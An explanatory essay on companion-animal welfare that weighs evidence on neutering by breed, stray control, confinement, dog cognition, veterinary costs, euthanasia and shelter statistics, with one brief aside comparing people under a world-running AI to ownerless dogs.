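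In most breeds, neutering made no clear difference to these diseases at any age. Neutered small dogs had no increase in joint disorders, and the 1,037 chihuahuas showed no effect. Some large breeds fared much worse. The table gives some of the bigger increases, as the percentage of dogs with at least one of the joint disorders or at least one of the cancers.

| Breed and sex | Disease | Intact dogs | Neutered dogs | Age at neutering |
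|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever, male | Joint disorder | 5% | 25% | Under 6 months |
| Golden retriever, female | Cancer | 5% | 17% | 6–11 months |
| German shepherd, male | Joint disorder | 6% | 19% | Under 6 months |
| Bernese mountain dog, male | Joint disorder | 4% | 23–24% | Under 2 years |
| Boxer, male | Cancer | 17% | 32% | Under 2 years |
| German pointer, female | Joint disorder | 2% | 38% | Under 6 months |
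| Newfoundland, female | Joint disorder | 7% | 39% | Under 1 year |

The usual explanation for the joint disorders is that sex hormones close the growth plates, the soft zones near the ends of a young animal's bones. Without the hormones, the bones grow for too long and the joint doesn't fit together properly. A heavy dog puts more load on that joint. *Assisting Decision-Making on Age of Neutering for Mixed Breed Dogs* (2020), by the same group, supports this explanation, since it found the extra joint risk in dogs over 20 kg. The explanation fits less well with Great Danes and Irish wolfhounds, which are enormous but showed no increase, although there were only 86 wolfhounds.

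Several of the figures rest on few animals. The Newfoundland sample contained only 39 neutered females of all ages, so the 39% in the table describes a handful of dogs. Forty breeds, two sexes and two groups of diseases also make 160 comparisons, before dividing the dogs by age, and about eight of those would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. Chance does not explain the results for golden retrievers and German shepherds, whose samples each include more than 1,200 dogs. Age does not explain them either. Intact dogs were somewhat younger at their last visit and so had less time to fall ill, but among male shepherds seen at eight or older, 33% of the early-neutered dogs had a joint disorder, compared with 2% of the intact ones.

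The researchers tracked only a few diseases, not the dogs' overall health. Hoffman and colleagues (2013) studied more than 40,000 dogs and found that neutered dogs were more likely to die of cancer but lived longer on average. Neutering probably doesn't explain all of the difference in lifespan, because a dog that dies at four months, before being neutered, is counted as intact.

The Davis records show little reason to avoid neutering small dogs, but they mostly support waiting with large ones. The 2024 guidelines recommend delaying neutering until one or two years of age in many large breeds, and leaving female golden retrievers and male Dobermans intact. The American custom of neutering all puppies in their first year, regardless of breed, is hard to defend on medical grounds.

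### Countries that rarely neuter dogs

The case for neutering every puppy has always depended more on reducing strays than on medical benefits. *Throwing the Baby Out With the Bath Water* (2019) traces the American custom to the early 1970s, when the number of stray dogs alarmed the public and the first subsidised neutering clinic opened. *Neutering of cats and dogs in Ireland* cites evidence that straying is more common where fewer owners neuter their pets. It also cites a study that found that 64% of American dogs and 82% of American cats were neutered.

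A country can keep stray dogs off its streets without widespread neutering, as Sweden has shown. Tasker (2007), in *Stray Animal Control Practices (Europe)*, a survey for two animal welfare charities, reports that Swedish owners had neutered fewer than 7% of bitches and 4% of male dogs. The country had about 950,000 dogs and no subsidised neutering, yet it had no strays, only pets that had got loose. More than nine in ten of those were home within a day.

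Swedes prevent strays by controlling dogs in ways other than neutering. Owners must register a dog and have it microchipped or tattooed, local rules require leads, and members of the public, the police and inspectors quickly pick up any unaccompanied dog. About 90% of the dogs are purebred, so they are expensive, and people don't readily abandon them. Norway had no strays either, although registration there was voluntary, and its law restricts neutering more than Sweden's does. Farstad explains that Norway's 1974 animal protection act allowed vets to neuter a dog only to treat an established disease, not to prevent one. The 2009 act that replaced it is a little less strict, but vets must still justify each case.

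Tasker's evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because it comes from questionnaires that animal welfare groups filled in, and hardly any country counted its strays. Tasker also tried to work out how Sweden had got rid of its stray dogs but could not, because nobody remembered a time when it had many. The Scandinavian record shows that a country can stay free of strays without neutering its dogs, but not whether a country with millions of strays could get rid of them without neutering.

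Norway has always been more willing to let owners neuter cats than dogs, because cats wander by themselves and produce homeless kittens. An official at its food safety authority told Science Norway that shutting every cat indoors would also be a welfare problem. The charity Animal Protection Norway rescues nearly 7,000 homeless animals a year and partly blames owners who leave cats and rabbits unneutered. Norwegians therefore rely on neutering for cats, which they allow to roam, and on confinement for dogs. Owners can give up one of these controls, but if they give up both, someone has to deal with the young.

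### Dogs without owners

India has an estimated 62 million street dogs, more than four times its number of owned dogs. The street dogs go where they like, choose their own company and breed freely. For *High early life mortality in free-ranging dogs is largely influenced by humans* (2016), Paul, Sen Majumder and colleagues followed 364 puppies from 95 litters in seven parts of West Bengal. Between 2010 and 2015 they walked the same lanes two or three times on each day of observation and recognised the puppies by their markings. They stopped following each puppy when it reached seven months, by which age dogs can usually breed.

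Only 19% of the puppies got that far. The researchers attributed 32% of the losses to natural causes such as disease, and 63% to people, who ran puppies over, beat them, poisoned them or carried them off. People were therefore responsible for losing about half of all the puppies in the study. Humans accounted for 3% of the losses in the first month, while the puppies stayed in the den, and 50% once the puppies came out.

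The true death rate was somewhat lower, because Paul and colleagues counted every puppy that people took away as dead unless it came back. Some of these puppies became pets. Most, according to the researchers, were taken by children who soon lost interest and abandoned them, and they usually starved. People preferred to take males, which is the main reason the median male lasted 80 days in the study and the median female 112.

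Street dogs that survive puppyhood still have short lives. *Technology for Improving Street Dog Welfare and Capturing Data in Digital Format* cites an average lifespan of 3.8 years for a spayed female on India's streets. The median for pet dogs in Britain is 12.5 years, although much of that gap must come from differences between the two countries in traffic, disease and veterinary care.

Owned dogs survive better than street dogs, but this comparison doesn't show how dogs would live without humans. Street dogs eat people's rubbish, sleep in doorways and die in traffic, and any passer-by has power over them even though no owner does. Tasker adds that dogs living truly independently of people survive poorly and raise few young. Death rates also don't show whether the dogs that reach adulthood enjoy their lives. An adult street dog with a territory and companions may have much that a dog alone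 in a flat lacks.

If a powerful AI ran most of the world, people who declined its care might not return to the life they had before. They might live more like the dogs of West Bengal, without a keeper, among things built for somebody else.

### Whether neutering should be routine

The AVMA encourages owners to neuter any cat or dog they do not intend to breed. Palmer, Corr and Sandøe (2012) conclude in *Inconvenient Desires* that such a policy is probably not ethically acceptable. They contrast the AVMA's policy with that of some European veterinary associations, which prefer to decide case by case when there is no real prospect of a litter.

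The argument depends on the word "routine". Surgery on a healthy animal needs a reason, and preventing puppies is not one if the owner already keeps the dog away from bitches. The remaining reasons are the dog's own health and the owner's convenience. The balance of health risks depends on species, sex, breed and age, so a single rule for all pets will be wrong for many of them. The later findings from Davis have strengthened this point since 2012. Convenience is a poor reason to operate on an animal that gains nothing from the surgery, particularly if training or a better fence would work instead.

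Defenders of neutering reply that it should be judged by its effects on animals overall, rather than on the individual dog. Faunalytics' *Exploring The Ethics Of Spay And Neuter* explains that people who focus on animal welfare support sterilisation because it reduces the total harm to animals. Badman-King (2018) argues against Palmer and colleagues in *Complete bollocks*, drawing on fieldwork about stray dogs in Romania, where many people strongly resist neutering. In West Bengal, the average litter had four puppies, of which about three disappeared before they were seven months old. Bitches breed about once a year, so spaying one would prevent roughly three such losses annually, which easily outweighs a modest risk to her joints.

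Preventing unplanned litters is a strong reason to spay a street dog in Kolkata, but a very weak one to spay a bitch in Stockholm who is unlikely to have a litter because she never leaves the house without a lead. The best case for a general rule is that owners misjudge this risk. They believe their gardens are secure, but dogs dig, and a vet cannot tell which clients will be careless. A vet in a town with a crowded shelter could reasonably recommend neutering to everybody for that reason, at least once the dogs are old enough, but a Swedish vet could not.

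Welfare charities support neutering to reduce the number of unwanted pets, but some animal rights advocates accept it for a different reason. These abolitionists hold that humans should stop keeping domestic animals altogether, because an animal that depends on people for everything is in an untenable position however kindly they treat it. Sterilisation would end the keeping of domestic animals within a generation.

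Counting harms also misses the effect on desire that the title *Inconvenient Desires* points to. Neutering reduces the wish to mate as well as the ability. An intact male who can smell a bitch in heat but can't reach her is miserable, while a castrated one hardly notices her. If only feelings matter, the castrated dog is better off. But anyone who thinks mating and rearing young are part of a good life for a dog will see their absence as a loss, even though the dog doesn't miss them.

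Hormone implants that temporarily suppress the testicles or ovaries became available in Norway in 2009. They let an owner see how a dog behaves without its sex hormones before deciding on surgery. *Beyond Castration and Culling* (Palmer, Pedersen and Sandøe, 2018) discusses the ethics of controlling animals' sexual behaviour in this way. Although an implant avoids surgery and permanent change, the owner still decides what the dog will want.

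### Life indoors

Swedish dogs are generally not neutered, but in exchange they have less freedom of movement, as do most pet dogs in rich countries. According to Tasker, Geneva once required every dog in public to wear both a lead and a muzzle, which left it little chance to run or play with other dogs.

The most common form of confinement is being left alone at home. Rehn and Keeling (2011) filmed twelve pet dogs in Sweden that were left home alone for half an hour, two hours and four hours. The dogs spent most of the time lying down, whatever the length of the absence. They greeted their owners more eagerly after two hours than after half an hour, but no more eagerly after four hours than after two. These results are mildly reassuring about short absences, but the study included only dogs with no history of trouble when alone, and four hours is only half a working day. Sweden requires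 owners to let a dog out at least every six hours during the day.

Other dogs cope badly. They howl, pant, drool, soil the floor or chew through the door. For *Prevalence, comorbidity, and breed differences in canine anxiety* (2020), Salonen, Sulkama and colleagues asked the owners of 13,715 Finnish dogs about such behaviour and found it in about 5% of them. Earlier studies found it in 14–20%. The difference is probably because Salonen and colleagues counted only dogs that did these things often. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the behaviour happens when the owner is out, and panting and pacing leave no evidence.

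*Early Life Experiences and Exercise Associate with Canine Anxieties* (Tiira and Lohi, 2015), an earlier Finnish survey, found that dogs with several anxieties spent less time alone than dogs with none, presumably because their owners had learned not to leave them. The anxious dogs had also received poorer care from their mothers and been separated from them at a different age from the calm dogs, and they did fewer activities with their owners. In Salonen's survey, dogs that could not bear to be alone were about four times as likely as others to be hyperactive or impulsive. Temperament and early life seem to matter at least as much as the owner's working hours, though surveys of this kind can't show what causes what.

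Confinement also makes it easier for a pet to get fat, and so can neutering in some animals. Bjørnvad and colleagues (2019) found that neutering raised the risk of obesity in male dogs but not in females. A Norwegian vet told Science Norway that neutered dogs can become obsessed with food and less active, and that owners can deal with this by feeding them less or walking them more.

Cats make it easier to compare indoor and outdoor life, because owners in similar homes make opposite choices. Many American vets advise keeping cats indoors, while most British owners let them out. Outdoor cats risk cars, fights and infections. O'Neill and colleagues (2015) examined 4,009 deaths of pet cats in England and found that injury was the most common cause, at 12.2%, just ahead of kidney disease, and led by a much wider margin among young cats. Indoor cats avoid most of these risks, but they tend to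 be heavier and more prone to a painful bladder inflammation that vets associate with stress and boredom.

A cat kept indoors will probably live longer, but whether its life is better depends on how much climbing, hunting and exploring matter to a cat, which the owner has to guess. An owner who buys climbing shelves and plays with the cat every evening can replace some of what it loses. An owner who keeps the cat in mainly to avoid the grief of a road accident is acting on their own interest, which may or may not match the cat's.

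### Wolves, dogs and a closed box

Dogs have lived under human control for thousands of years, and some researchers think this has made them less able to solve problems by themselves. In 2015 Monique Udell of Oregon State University gave the same puzzle to ten pet dogs, ten shelter dogs and ten human-raised wolves. *Wolves found to be better at problem-solving task than domesticated dogs* (Yirka, 2015) describes how each animal sniffed a sausage before a person put the sausage in a plastic box with a snap-on lid attached to a short rope. To get the sausage, the animal had to hold the box down and pull the rope. Each animal had two minutes alone, two minutes with a familiar person standing by without reacting, and two minutes with that person urging it on.

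Eight of the ten wolves opened the box when alone, and eight did so with the silent person present. Only one of the twenty dogs opened it in each case. If dogs and wolves were equally good at the task, a gap that large in the wolves' favour would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand experiments. With encouragement, four of the ten shelter dogs succeeded, compared with one of the ten pet dogs. In groups that small, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that living in a home makes a dog worse at this task than living in a shelter.

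The dogs were strong and smart enough to open the box, but they mostly didn't try for long. Milius's *Wolves beat dogs at problem-solving test* reports that the wolves spent about 90% of each trial working on the box and barely glanced at the person, while the dogs gave up and gazed at the person. Udell suggested that this might reflect a general dependence on human action, or deference to it.

Many researchers read the gaze more favourably, as a request for help, which is sensible when a dog lives with people who can solve the problem for it. The idea goes back to Ádám Miklósi and colleagues, who in 2003 trained nine dogs and nine wolves to open a box and then glued it shut. The dogs were more likely than the wolves to turn to a human face. *Synchronous citizen science with dogs* (2024) describes later work by Marshall-Pescini and colleagues, in which dogs facing an impossible task looked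 more at an owner who was paying attention than at one who was not, as we would expect if they were asking for help. Clive Wynne of Arizona State University sums up this view by calling wolves practical problem solvers and dogs social ones.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because Udell's dogs did just as badly when they were alone and had nobody to ask. In *The role of domestication and experience in ‘looking back’ towards humans*, Marshall-Pescini, Rao and colleagues (2017) gave an unsolvable task to wolves, pet dogs, free-ranging dogs and dogs raised in the same way as the wolves. The wolves kept trying longer than any of the dogs. In both species, the animals that gave up soonest also looked at the human soonest and for longest, so some of the looking may be what animals do once they stop trying. Lazzaroni and colleagues (2020) raise the same doubt in *Why do dogs look back at the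 human in an impossible task?*, whose subtitle suggests that researchers may have over-interpreted the behaviour.

Wynne's explanation puts more of the blame on owners. He argues that pet dogs learn early that people get angry when they steal food, so they leave a closed container of human food alone. "We teach our dogs to be stupid," Wynne told Milius. The wolves had grown up in an outdoor enclosure where nobody scolded them for taking food. Udell also tested one eight-week-old puppy, too young to have had much training, and it opened the box. That is what we would expect if Wynne is right, and it would be surprising if dogs' lack of persistence were purely inherited, though a single puppy proves nothing.

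These explanations are compatible, and training probably adds to a difference that breeding started. Either way, the dogs had the ability but did not use it. An owner who always opens the box will never find out what the dog can do, and could easily assume that it can't open the box itself. This hardly matters for a pet in a safe home, where someone feeds it, but it matters a great deal if the owner dies or abandons the dog.

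### Earning a reward and being given one

McGowan, Rehn and colleagues (2014), in *Positive affect and learning*, tested whether twelve beagles cared about controlling a reward as well as getting it. They trained each dog to work certain devices, then put it in a new place where working one gave access to food, a person or another dog. When one dog in a matched pair earned its reward by completing the task, its partner got the same reward after exactly the same wait, whatever it did. The dogs later swapped roles. Because the reward and its timing were identical, any difference in behaviour came from the dog's control over the reward.

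The dogs that had control wagged their tails more and moved around more. The others chewed the equipment, which the researchers took as a sign of frustration. Food excited the dogs most, and another dog excited them least. Pacific Standard's *Do Dogs Get That Eureka! Feeling?* quotes McGowan and colleagues' conclusion that chances to solve problems and make decisions matter to an animal's emotional life and welfare.

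The experiment is limited evidence about ordinary gifts. The partner dogs had learned that devices make things happen, but then faced one that did nothing and a reward whose timing they could not predict. A pet that gets dinner at six every evening faces neither problem. Cimarelli, Schoesswender and colleagues (2020), in *Partial rewarding during clicker training does not improve naïve dogs’ learning speed*, found that dogs whose trainer rewarded them only some of the time became more pessimistic, so unpredictability may be unpleasant in itself. To separate its effect from that of not earning the reward, a study would have to compare dogs that earn a reward with dogs that receive it on a schedule they know.

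In the best-known experiment on loss of control, Seligman and Maier (1967, *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*) gave electric shocks to dogs strapped into a harness. Eight dogs could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Eight others received the same shocks for the same time, but their panels did nothing. A day later, the researchers put all of them, and eight dogs that had received no shocks, into a box where they could escape shocks by jumping a low barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had lacked control failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials. None of the dogs that had been able to stop the shocks did so badly. Both groups had received the same shocks, so the passivity came from having had no control over them.

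The researchers called this learned helplessness because they thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did would help. Half a century later, Maier and Seligman (2016) concluded that they had the theory backwards. Work on rats' brains had convinced them that passivity is the normal response to prolonged pain and that an animal learns it has control, if it gets the chance. The experience of having control also protects the animal later, when it meets something it cannot escape. If they are right, a young animal needs practice at making things happen, and sparing it every difficulty would leave it less able to cope.

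A well-kept pet lives very differently from a dog in a shock harness, and a comfortable pet should not be treated as a case of learned helplessness. But the experiments suggest that owners could help their dogs by giving them control over small things, which is easy to do. For example, an owner can let a dog choose the route of its walk or work its breakfast out of a puzzle toy.

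## Veterinary care, abandonment and euthanasia

Owners' control over a pet's body also gives the animal access to medicine that few strays receive. Vets now give dogs and cats chemotherapy, replace their hips and fit them with pacemakers. *Is Pet Health Insurance Able to Improve Veterinary Care?* (Becker, Volk and Kunzmann, 2022) observes that veterinary standards are approaching those of human medicine and that costs are rising as a result. The American Pet Products Association, a trade body, estimated that Americans spent about $152 billion on their pets in 2024, including about $40 billion on veterinary care and products.

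A dog with bloat, or gastric dilatation-volvulus, will almost certainly die soon without treatment, but 80–90% of dogs survive with veterinary surgery. The stomach swells, twists and presses on the large blood vessels in the abdomen, so less blood returns to the heart and the dog goes into shock.

### Deciding for a patient who cannot consent

A sick dog cannot weigh a month of chemotherapy against another year of life, so its owner has to decide, usually on a vet's advice. Nobody can explain to the dog why it feels ill or that it will feel better later. How much discomfort a longer life justifies depends partly on what an animal's life is worth, and *The value of animal life* distinguishes three views. On the first view, life has no value in itself, so only the quality of the dog's days counts. On the second, life has value as long as it is worth living for the dog, so a good year can outweigh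 a bad month. On the third, life has value beyond what the dog gets out of it, so there may be reason to prolong even a poor life. People who agree about how much a dog is suffering can therefore still disagree about whether to treat it.

Vets have developed questionnaires to help owners decide whether to euthanize a pet. One of them, the HHHHHMM scale, covers hurt, hunger, hydration, hygiene, happiness, mobility and whether the animal has more good days than bad. The owner scores each item from 0 to 10, and a total above 35 suggests that the animal's quality of life is still acceptable. Because the scores are added together, a dog in severe pain can pass if it eats well and stays clean. The scale is more useful for spotting a decline, provided the owner starts filling it in before the final crisis.

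Few owners seem to use a structured tool to assess their pet's condition when deciding on euthanasia. Kiss, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Influencing Decision-Making in Companion Animal Euthanasia*, surveyed 228 people who had helped decide to euthanise a pet. Just over half judged the animal's condition mainly by watching it, 39.2% relied on a vet's advice and 7.3% used a structured tool. Emotional attachment to the animal influenced the decision for 69.3% of respondents, by their own account. Attachment makes owners watch closely, but it can also make them wait too long. The researchers recruited through social media and more than two-thirds of the respondents were German, so the percentages may not hold for owners in general.

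### When treatment costs too much

Gallup's *State of Pet Care Study* (2025), a survey of nearly 2,500 American dog and cat owners, found that in the past year 52% had declined recommended care or had failed to take a pet to the vet when they thought it needed to go. Of these, 71% said they could not afford the care or did not think it was worth the cost. Owners mostly declined routine care such as blood tests and check-ups, but 7% of owners had turned down life-saving surgery. One in ten of those who declined care said the pet died within three months, though some of these animals would have died anyway.

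Richer and poorer owners gave different reasons for declining care. In households earning less than $36,000 a year, 64% of those who declined said they could not afford it and 16% said it was not worth the cost. In households earning at least $90,000, the figures were 33% and 44%. Becker and colleagues similarly divide owners by how much money they can spare and how willing they are to spend it on the animal. Insurance helps willing owners who cannot raise several thousand dollars at short notice. It does not help those who cannot afford the premium, or those who have the money but do not want to spend it on the animal.

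PetSmart Charities' *Cost of Care Continues to Strain Veterinary Care Access* (2026) describes a second Gallup survey, in which 41% of 933 American vets said that owners in their practice at least sometimes chose euthanasia because they could not afford treatment. Cheaper treatment might save some of these animals, but vets and owners disagree about how often vets offer it. Among the vets, 81% said they often or always recommended an alternative when an owner declined care because of cost, while 73% of owners who had declined care for that reason said nobody had offered them one. Owners' finances also affect care in Britain, where 47% of veterinary staff in *Barriers to the delivery of contextualised care* said these finances always influenced how they cared for individual patients, and another 43% said they often did.

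These surveys count vets and owners, not animals, so they cannot show how many pets die for lack of money. Dogs with bloat provide better evidence, because surgery is expensive but usually works. *The Effect of Pet Insurance on Presurgical Euthanasia of Dogs* (Boller, Nemanic and colleagues, 2020) compared 51 insured and 209 uninsured dogs that arrived at 24 Australian emergency clinics with bloat in 2017 and 2018. Vets euthanised 10% of the insured dogs before surgery and 37% of the uninsured ones. Of the dogs that had the operation, 86% went home. After the researchers adjusted for age, severity and other differences, uninsured dogs had 7.4 times the odds of euthanasia before surgery. Because the study included so few insured dogs, the true figure could be anywhere between 2 and 37.

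If vets had euthanised uninsured dogs before surgery at the same rate as insured dogs, about 20 would have died this way instead of 77. That would mean roughly 57 dogs, more than a quarter of the uninsured group, were euthanised because of cost, and most of them would have survived an operation. This estimate may be too high. People who buy insurance may already be more willing to spend money on a dog, and the insured cases came from claims records, which would miss any dog whose owner never made a claim.

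Most pets that die are old or have illnesses that money cannot cure, so bloat is not a typical case. In Kiss and colleagues' survey, only 3.9% of owners said finances had influenced their decision to euthanize, although some may have been reluctant to admit it. Cost is probably the deciding factor in a small share of all pet deaths, but in a large share of those where an expensive operation would have worked.

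### Whose interest euthanasia serves

Most pet dogs in Britain die by euthanasia, at a time a person chooses. *Ethical and Practical Considerations Associated with Companion Animal Euthanasia* cites a study of more than 29,000 dogs, 89% of which were euthanised by vets. "Euthanasia" comes from the Greek for "a good death", and in human medicine it implies mercy. The AVMA's guidelines require a humane method and say that the death should be in the animal's interest "and/or because it is a matter of welfare", but they are unclear about which reasons are good enough.

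A vet who euthanizes an old cat in untreatable pain acts in the cat's interest. The case is harder when a dog has bloat and its owner cannot pay for surgery. Without surgery, a quick death is better for the dog than a slow one. But surgery would have been better still, and the owner ruled it out because they could not afford it, not for the dog's sake.

Euthanasia for behaviour mainly protects people and other animals. In *Factors associated with behavioral euthanasia in pet dogs*, researchers asked 690 owners to rank up to three problems that had led them to have a dog killed. Of these owners, 78.6% listed aggression towards people, 64.7% aggression towards other animals, and 52.8% fear, anxiety or stress. A dog that is frightened every day may have a poor life as well as being dangerous, so euthanasia may sometimes serve both the dog's interests and its owner's safety. Behaviour is also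 a leading reason for euthanasia in some shelters. RSPCA Australia euthanised 2,768 dogs in 2024–25, about 60% for behaviour and 34% for medical reasons.

Euthanasia for convenience serves only the owner. *Animal Welfare Considerations and Ethical Dilemmas* gives the example of an owner who wants his hunting dog killed because it has gone blind and he wants to replace it. Where the law treats a pet simply as property, an owner may ask for its death for any reason, although a vet may refuse. One experienced German vet told Kiss and colleagues that he turned down requests he thought unjustified and had sometimes taken ownership of an animal to keep it alive.

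Turkish law is stricter and generally prohibits euthanasia, with exceptions for painful or incurable illness, some infectious diseases and uncontrollable dangerous behaviour. It does not list cost as a ground. In *Clinical Veterinarian Perspectives on Euthanasia for Pets*, Danış and Yaşar (2026) asked 374 vets in Türkiye how far they would agree to 14 hypothetical euthanasia requests, each for a cat, a dog and a small mammal. In one, the owner would rather buy a new animal than pay to treat the old one. The vets agreed more readily if the patient was a small mammal, possibly because an animal such as a hamster costs so little to replace, though the researchers did not ask about this. Vets who had pets were less willing to agree in 13 of the 14 cases.

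Nobody knows how many healthy pets private vets kill at their owners' request. The No Kill Advocacy Center's *The Do No Harm Act* proposes a ban on killing any healthy or treatable pet, even if the family asks. The group cites a study in which staff examined dogs brought in by their owners for euthanasia, talked to the owners, and found 36.9% of the dogs suitable for adoption. Some shelters already ask for a reason. At OC Animal Care in California, owners who request euthanasia must prove that the animal is suffering or is a danger to the public, according to the shelter's *Shelter Animals Count National Shelter Statistics Project Data Matrix* (2026).

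### What happens in a shelter

Owners who cannot or will not keep a pet can also hand it over to a shelter, which shelter workers call relinquishment. The best American figures come from Shelter Animals Count, a national database run by the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA). According to the ASPCA's *U.S. Animal Shelter Statistics*, 5.8 million dogs and cats entered shelters and rescue groups in 2025. Of these, 59% were strays and 30% were surrendered by their owners.

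Shelter staff usually scan a stray for a microchip and keep it for a few days so that its owner has time to claim it. A relinquished animal often gets no waiting period, because its owner has already given it up. Staff then check each animal's health and decide whether it is safe to offer for adoption. Some shelters test dogs by provoking them, for instance by pulling a food bowl away with a rubber hand.

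Patronek and Bradley (2016) argued in *No better than flipping a coin* that shelter behavior tests fail too many safe dogs. Suppose 10 dogs in every 100 are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of them but also fails 20% of the safe ones. The test will fail 8 dangerous dogs and 18 safe ones, so more than two-thirds of the dogs that fail are safe. A kennel also frightens many dogs, which makes them behave worse than they would at home.

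Most animals leave alive. The table gives the ASPCA's national estimates for 2025.

| | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Entered from the community | 2.8 million | 3 million |
| Adopted | 2 million | 2.2 million |
| Returned to owner (for cats, or released where found) | 542,000 | 362,000 |
| Transferred to another organisation | 530,000 | 376,000 |
| Euthanised | 320,000 | 277,000 |

The outcomes add up to more than the intakes, largely because a dog that moves from a shelter to a rescue group and then finds a home counts as both a transfer and an adoption. The ASPCA gives the euthanasia rate as 8%, but the 597,000 animals that shelters euthanised equal about 10% of the 5.8 million that came in from the community. The ASPCA appears to get the lower figure by counting each transferred animal as a new arrival. Its *Shelter Animals Count Releases 2025 Annual Data Report* (2026) gives a wider total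 of 757,000 "non-live outcomes", which also includes animals that died or went missing in care.

A shelter animal's chances depend heavily on its location, size and age. Caddo Parish's *2025 Shelter Statistics* (2026) show that this Louisiana shelter took in 6,151 animals and euthanised 1,497 dogs and 281 cats. By contrast, Fugate (2026) reports that 9% of outcomes in New England were non-live, compared with 11% nationally. Shelters there have room for animals from elsewhere, and 23% of their arrivals are transfers. Best Friends Animal Society's *The most up-to-date animal shelter statistics available* reports that dogs over 40 pounds wait nearly twice as long for a home as smaller dogs, and that kittens younger than six weeks account for 47.5% of cat deaths in shelters.

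### Why owners give pets up

Studies disagree about how often people give up pets because of money. *The Impact of the Social Determinants of Human Health*, a review, found that low income was the reason researchers reported most often. In *Association of Socioeconomic Status and Reasons for Companion Animal Relinquishment*, financial difficulty ranked third, although owners from poorer areas were more likely to mention it. They cited vets' fees, the cost of neutering and lost jobs.

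Part of the disagreement probably comes from asking people for a single reason. Someone who moves to a flat that bans dogs may write "moving" on the form, even if the real problem was that flats allowing dogs cost more. People may also prefer to give a shelter worker a reason that sounds respectable.

Shelter records also leave out owners who find their pet a new home themselves. *Goodbye to a Good Friend* (Weiss et al., 2015) surveyed Americans who had given up a pet within the previous five years. About 37% had given it to a friend or relative and 36% had taken it to a shelter. Nearly half blamed a problem with the animal, such as its behaviour or health, while 27% blamed family circumstances and 18% housing. Cheap veterinary care, help with training or a landlord who accepts dogs would let some owners keep their pets.

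### What "no-kill" means

A no-kill shelter still kills some animals. Best Friends Animal Society, which campaigns for every American shelter to become no-kill, defines the term as saving at least 90% of the dogs and cats that come in. The remaining 10% allows for animals too ill to save or too dangerous to rehome. The society's *2025 National Shelter Data Report* puts the national save rate at 82.5% and finds that 68% of shelters have reached the 90% benchmark.

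The report also gives 396,000 as the number of animals "killed" in 2025, but this is the number of extra animals that shelters would have had to save for every shelter to reach a 90% save rate. It leaves out deaths within each shelter's 10% allowance, so it is much lower than the ASPCA's 597,000, even though the ASPCA counts only euthanasia.

The 90% benchmark is a convenient average that can mislead about a particular shelter. A shelter that accepts every animal might receive 1,000 in a year, 150 of them beyond help. If it saved all the others, its save rate would be 85%, below the benchmark. Another shelter that accepts only young, healthy animals might also receive 1,000, with just 20 beyond help. It could kill 80 healthy animals as well and still call itself no-kill. Publicly run shelters often have little choice about which animals they accept, and Maddie's Fund (2025) reports that government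 shelters received 48% of all intakes in the first half of 2025.

Most shelters also leave some deaths out of the calculation. Animal Care Centers of NYC's *Shelter Animals Count Data* (2026) gives a placement rate of 90%, which excludes 143 animals that died in care and 1,509 pets that received low-cost end-of-life services. San Diego Humane Society (2025) euthanised 6,589 animals in its 2025 financial year but counted only 2,578 of them when calculating its live release rate of 91%. It left out free-roaming cats, along with unhealthy pets whose owners had asked for euthanasia.

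Excluding dying pets from the rate makes sense, because otherwise a shelter that offered poor families a cheap and painless death for an old dog would look worse than one that turned them away. But the exclusion also makes the rate depend on how carefully staff check that a pet is really dying.

The rate also doesn't show what happens to animals that stay in a kennel for months, or that are turned away because the shelter is full. Shelter Animals Count's *2024 Mid-Year Report* (2024) found that 322,000 more animals entered the system than left it in the first half of that year. Some of the surplus is seasonal, since many kittens arrive in spring, but a shelter that keeps filling up must eventually find more homes, refuse animals or kill some.

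### The fall since the 1970s

American shelters kill far fewer animals than they used to. Rowan and Kartal (2018), in *Dog Population & Dog Sheltering Trends in the United States of America*, cite an estimate by the Humane Society of the United States that shelters euthanised about 13.5 million dogs and cats in 1973, roughly a fifth of the pet population. The society's estimate for 1985 was between 7.6 and 10 million. The ASPCA's estimates were 2.6 million for 2011 and 597,000 for 2025.

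The early figures are rough because nobody had a complete list of shelters, so researchers scaled up from the ones that answered surveys. Other estimates for the 1970s range from about 12 to 20 million. Today's national totals are also estimates, because many shelters and rescue groups still do not report. But even the lowest figure for the 1970s implies a fall of about 95%, while the number of pets has more than doubled. Rowan and Kartal attribute much of the early decline to neutering and to licence fees that were higher for intact animals. More recently, adoption has probably helped too.

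A rough calculation shows what the current figure means for one animal. The AVMA's estimates for 2025 add up to 163.6 million pet dogs and cats. Dividing the year's shelter euthanasia by that population gives the annual risk:

597,000 ÷ 163,600,000 = 0.365%

If the risk stays the same every year, the chance that a shelter will euthanise the animal at some point in a twelve-year life is:

1 − (1 − 0.00365)¹² = 4.3%

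That is about one in 23, which is too high for a typical pet because many of the animals that died had no owner, and the population figure counts only pets. If relinquished animals made up 30% of the deaths, as they did of the intakes, and no stray had ever been a pet, the lifetime risk would fall to about 1.3%. The real figure is probably between the two, since some strays are lost or abandoned pets.

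The risk also varies widely around the average. A small neutered dog with a prosperous owner in Vermont faces almost no risk, while a large dog whose owner is about to lose their home in Louisiana faces a serious one. The calculation excludes healthy pets that private vets kill at the owner's request.

### The dispute over killing healthy animals

*Killing Animals in Animal Shelters* (Palmer, 2006) sets out three ways to judge the killing of healthy, unwanted animals. One is utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on welfare. A utilitarian can accept a painless death because it frees a kennel place for another animal that might find a home. But a utilitarian should also count the good years the dead animal would have had, so the case for killing is strong only if the animal would otherwise have had a miserable life or if its death saves another.

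The philosopher Tom Regan rejected this reasoning because he thought animals had rights. He held that a painless death still harms a healthy dog by taking away everything it would have enjoyed, and that benefits to other animals cannot make up for that harm. This fits the way most people think about killing humans. It is less helpful to a shelter worker whose kennels are full, since turning new animals away may also lead to their deaths.

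In *Animal Ethics in Context*, Palmer (2010) argues for a relational approach, in which people's duties to an animal depend on their history with it as well as on what it can feel. People may therefore owe one animal help that they do not owe another with a similar mind. For example, people made domestic dogs dependent on human care, so people owe dogs that care. A feral cat that can look after itself has a stronger claim to be left alone.

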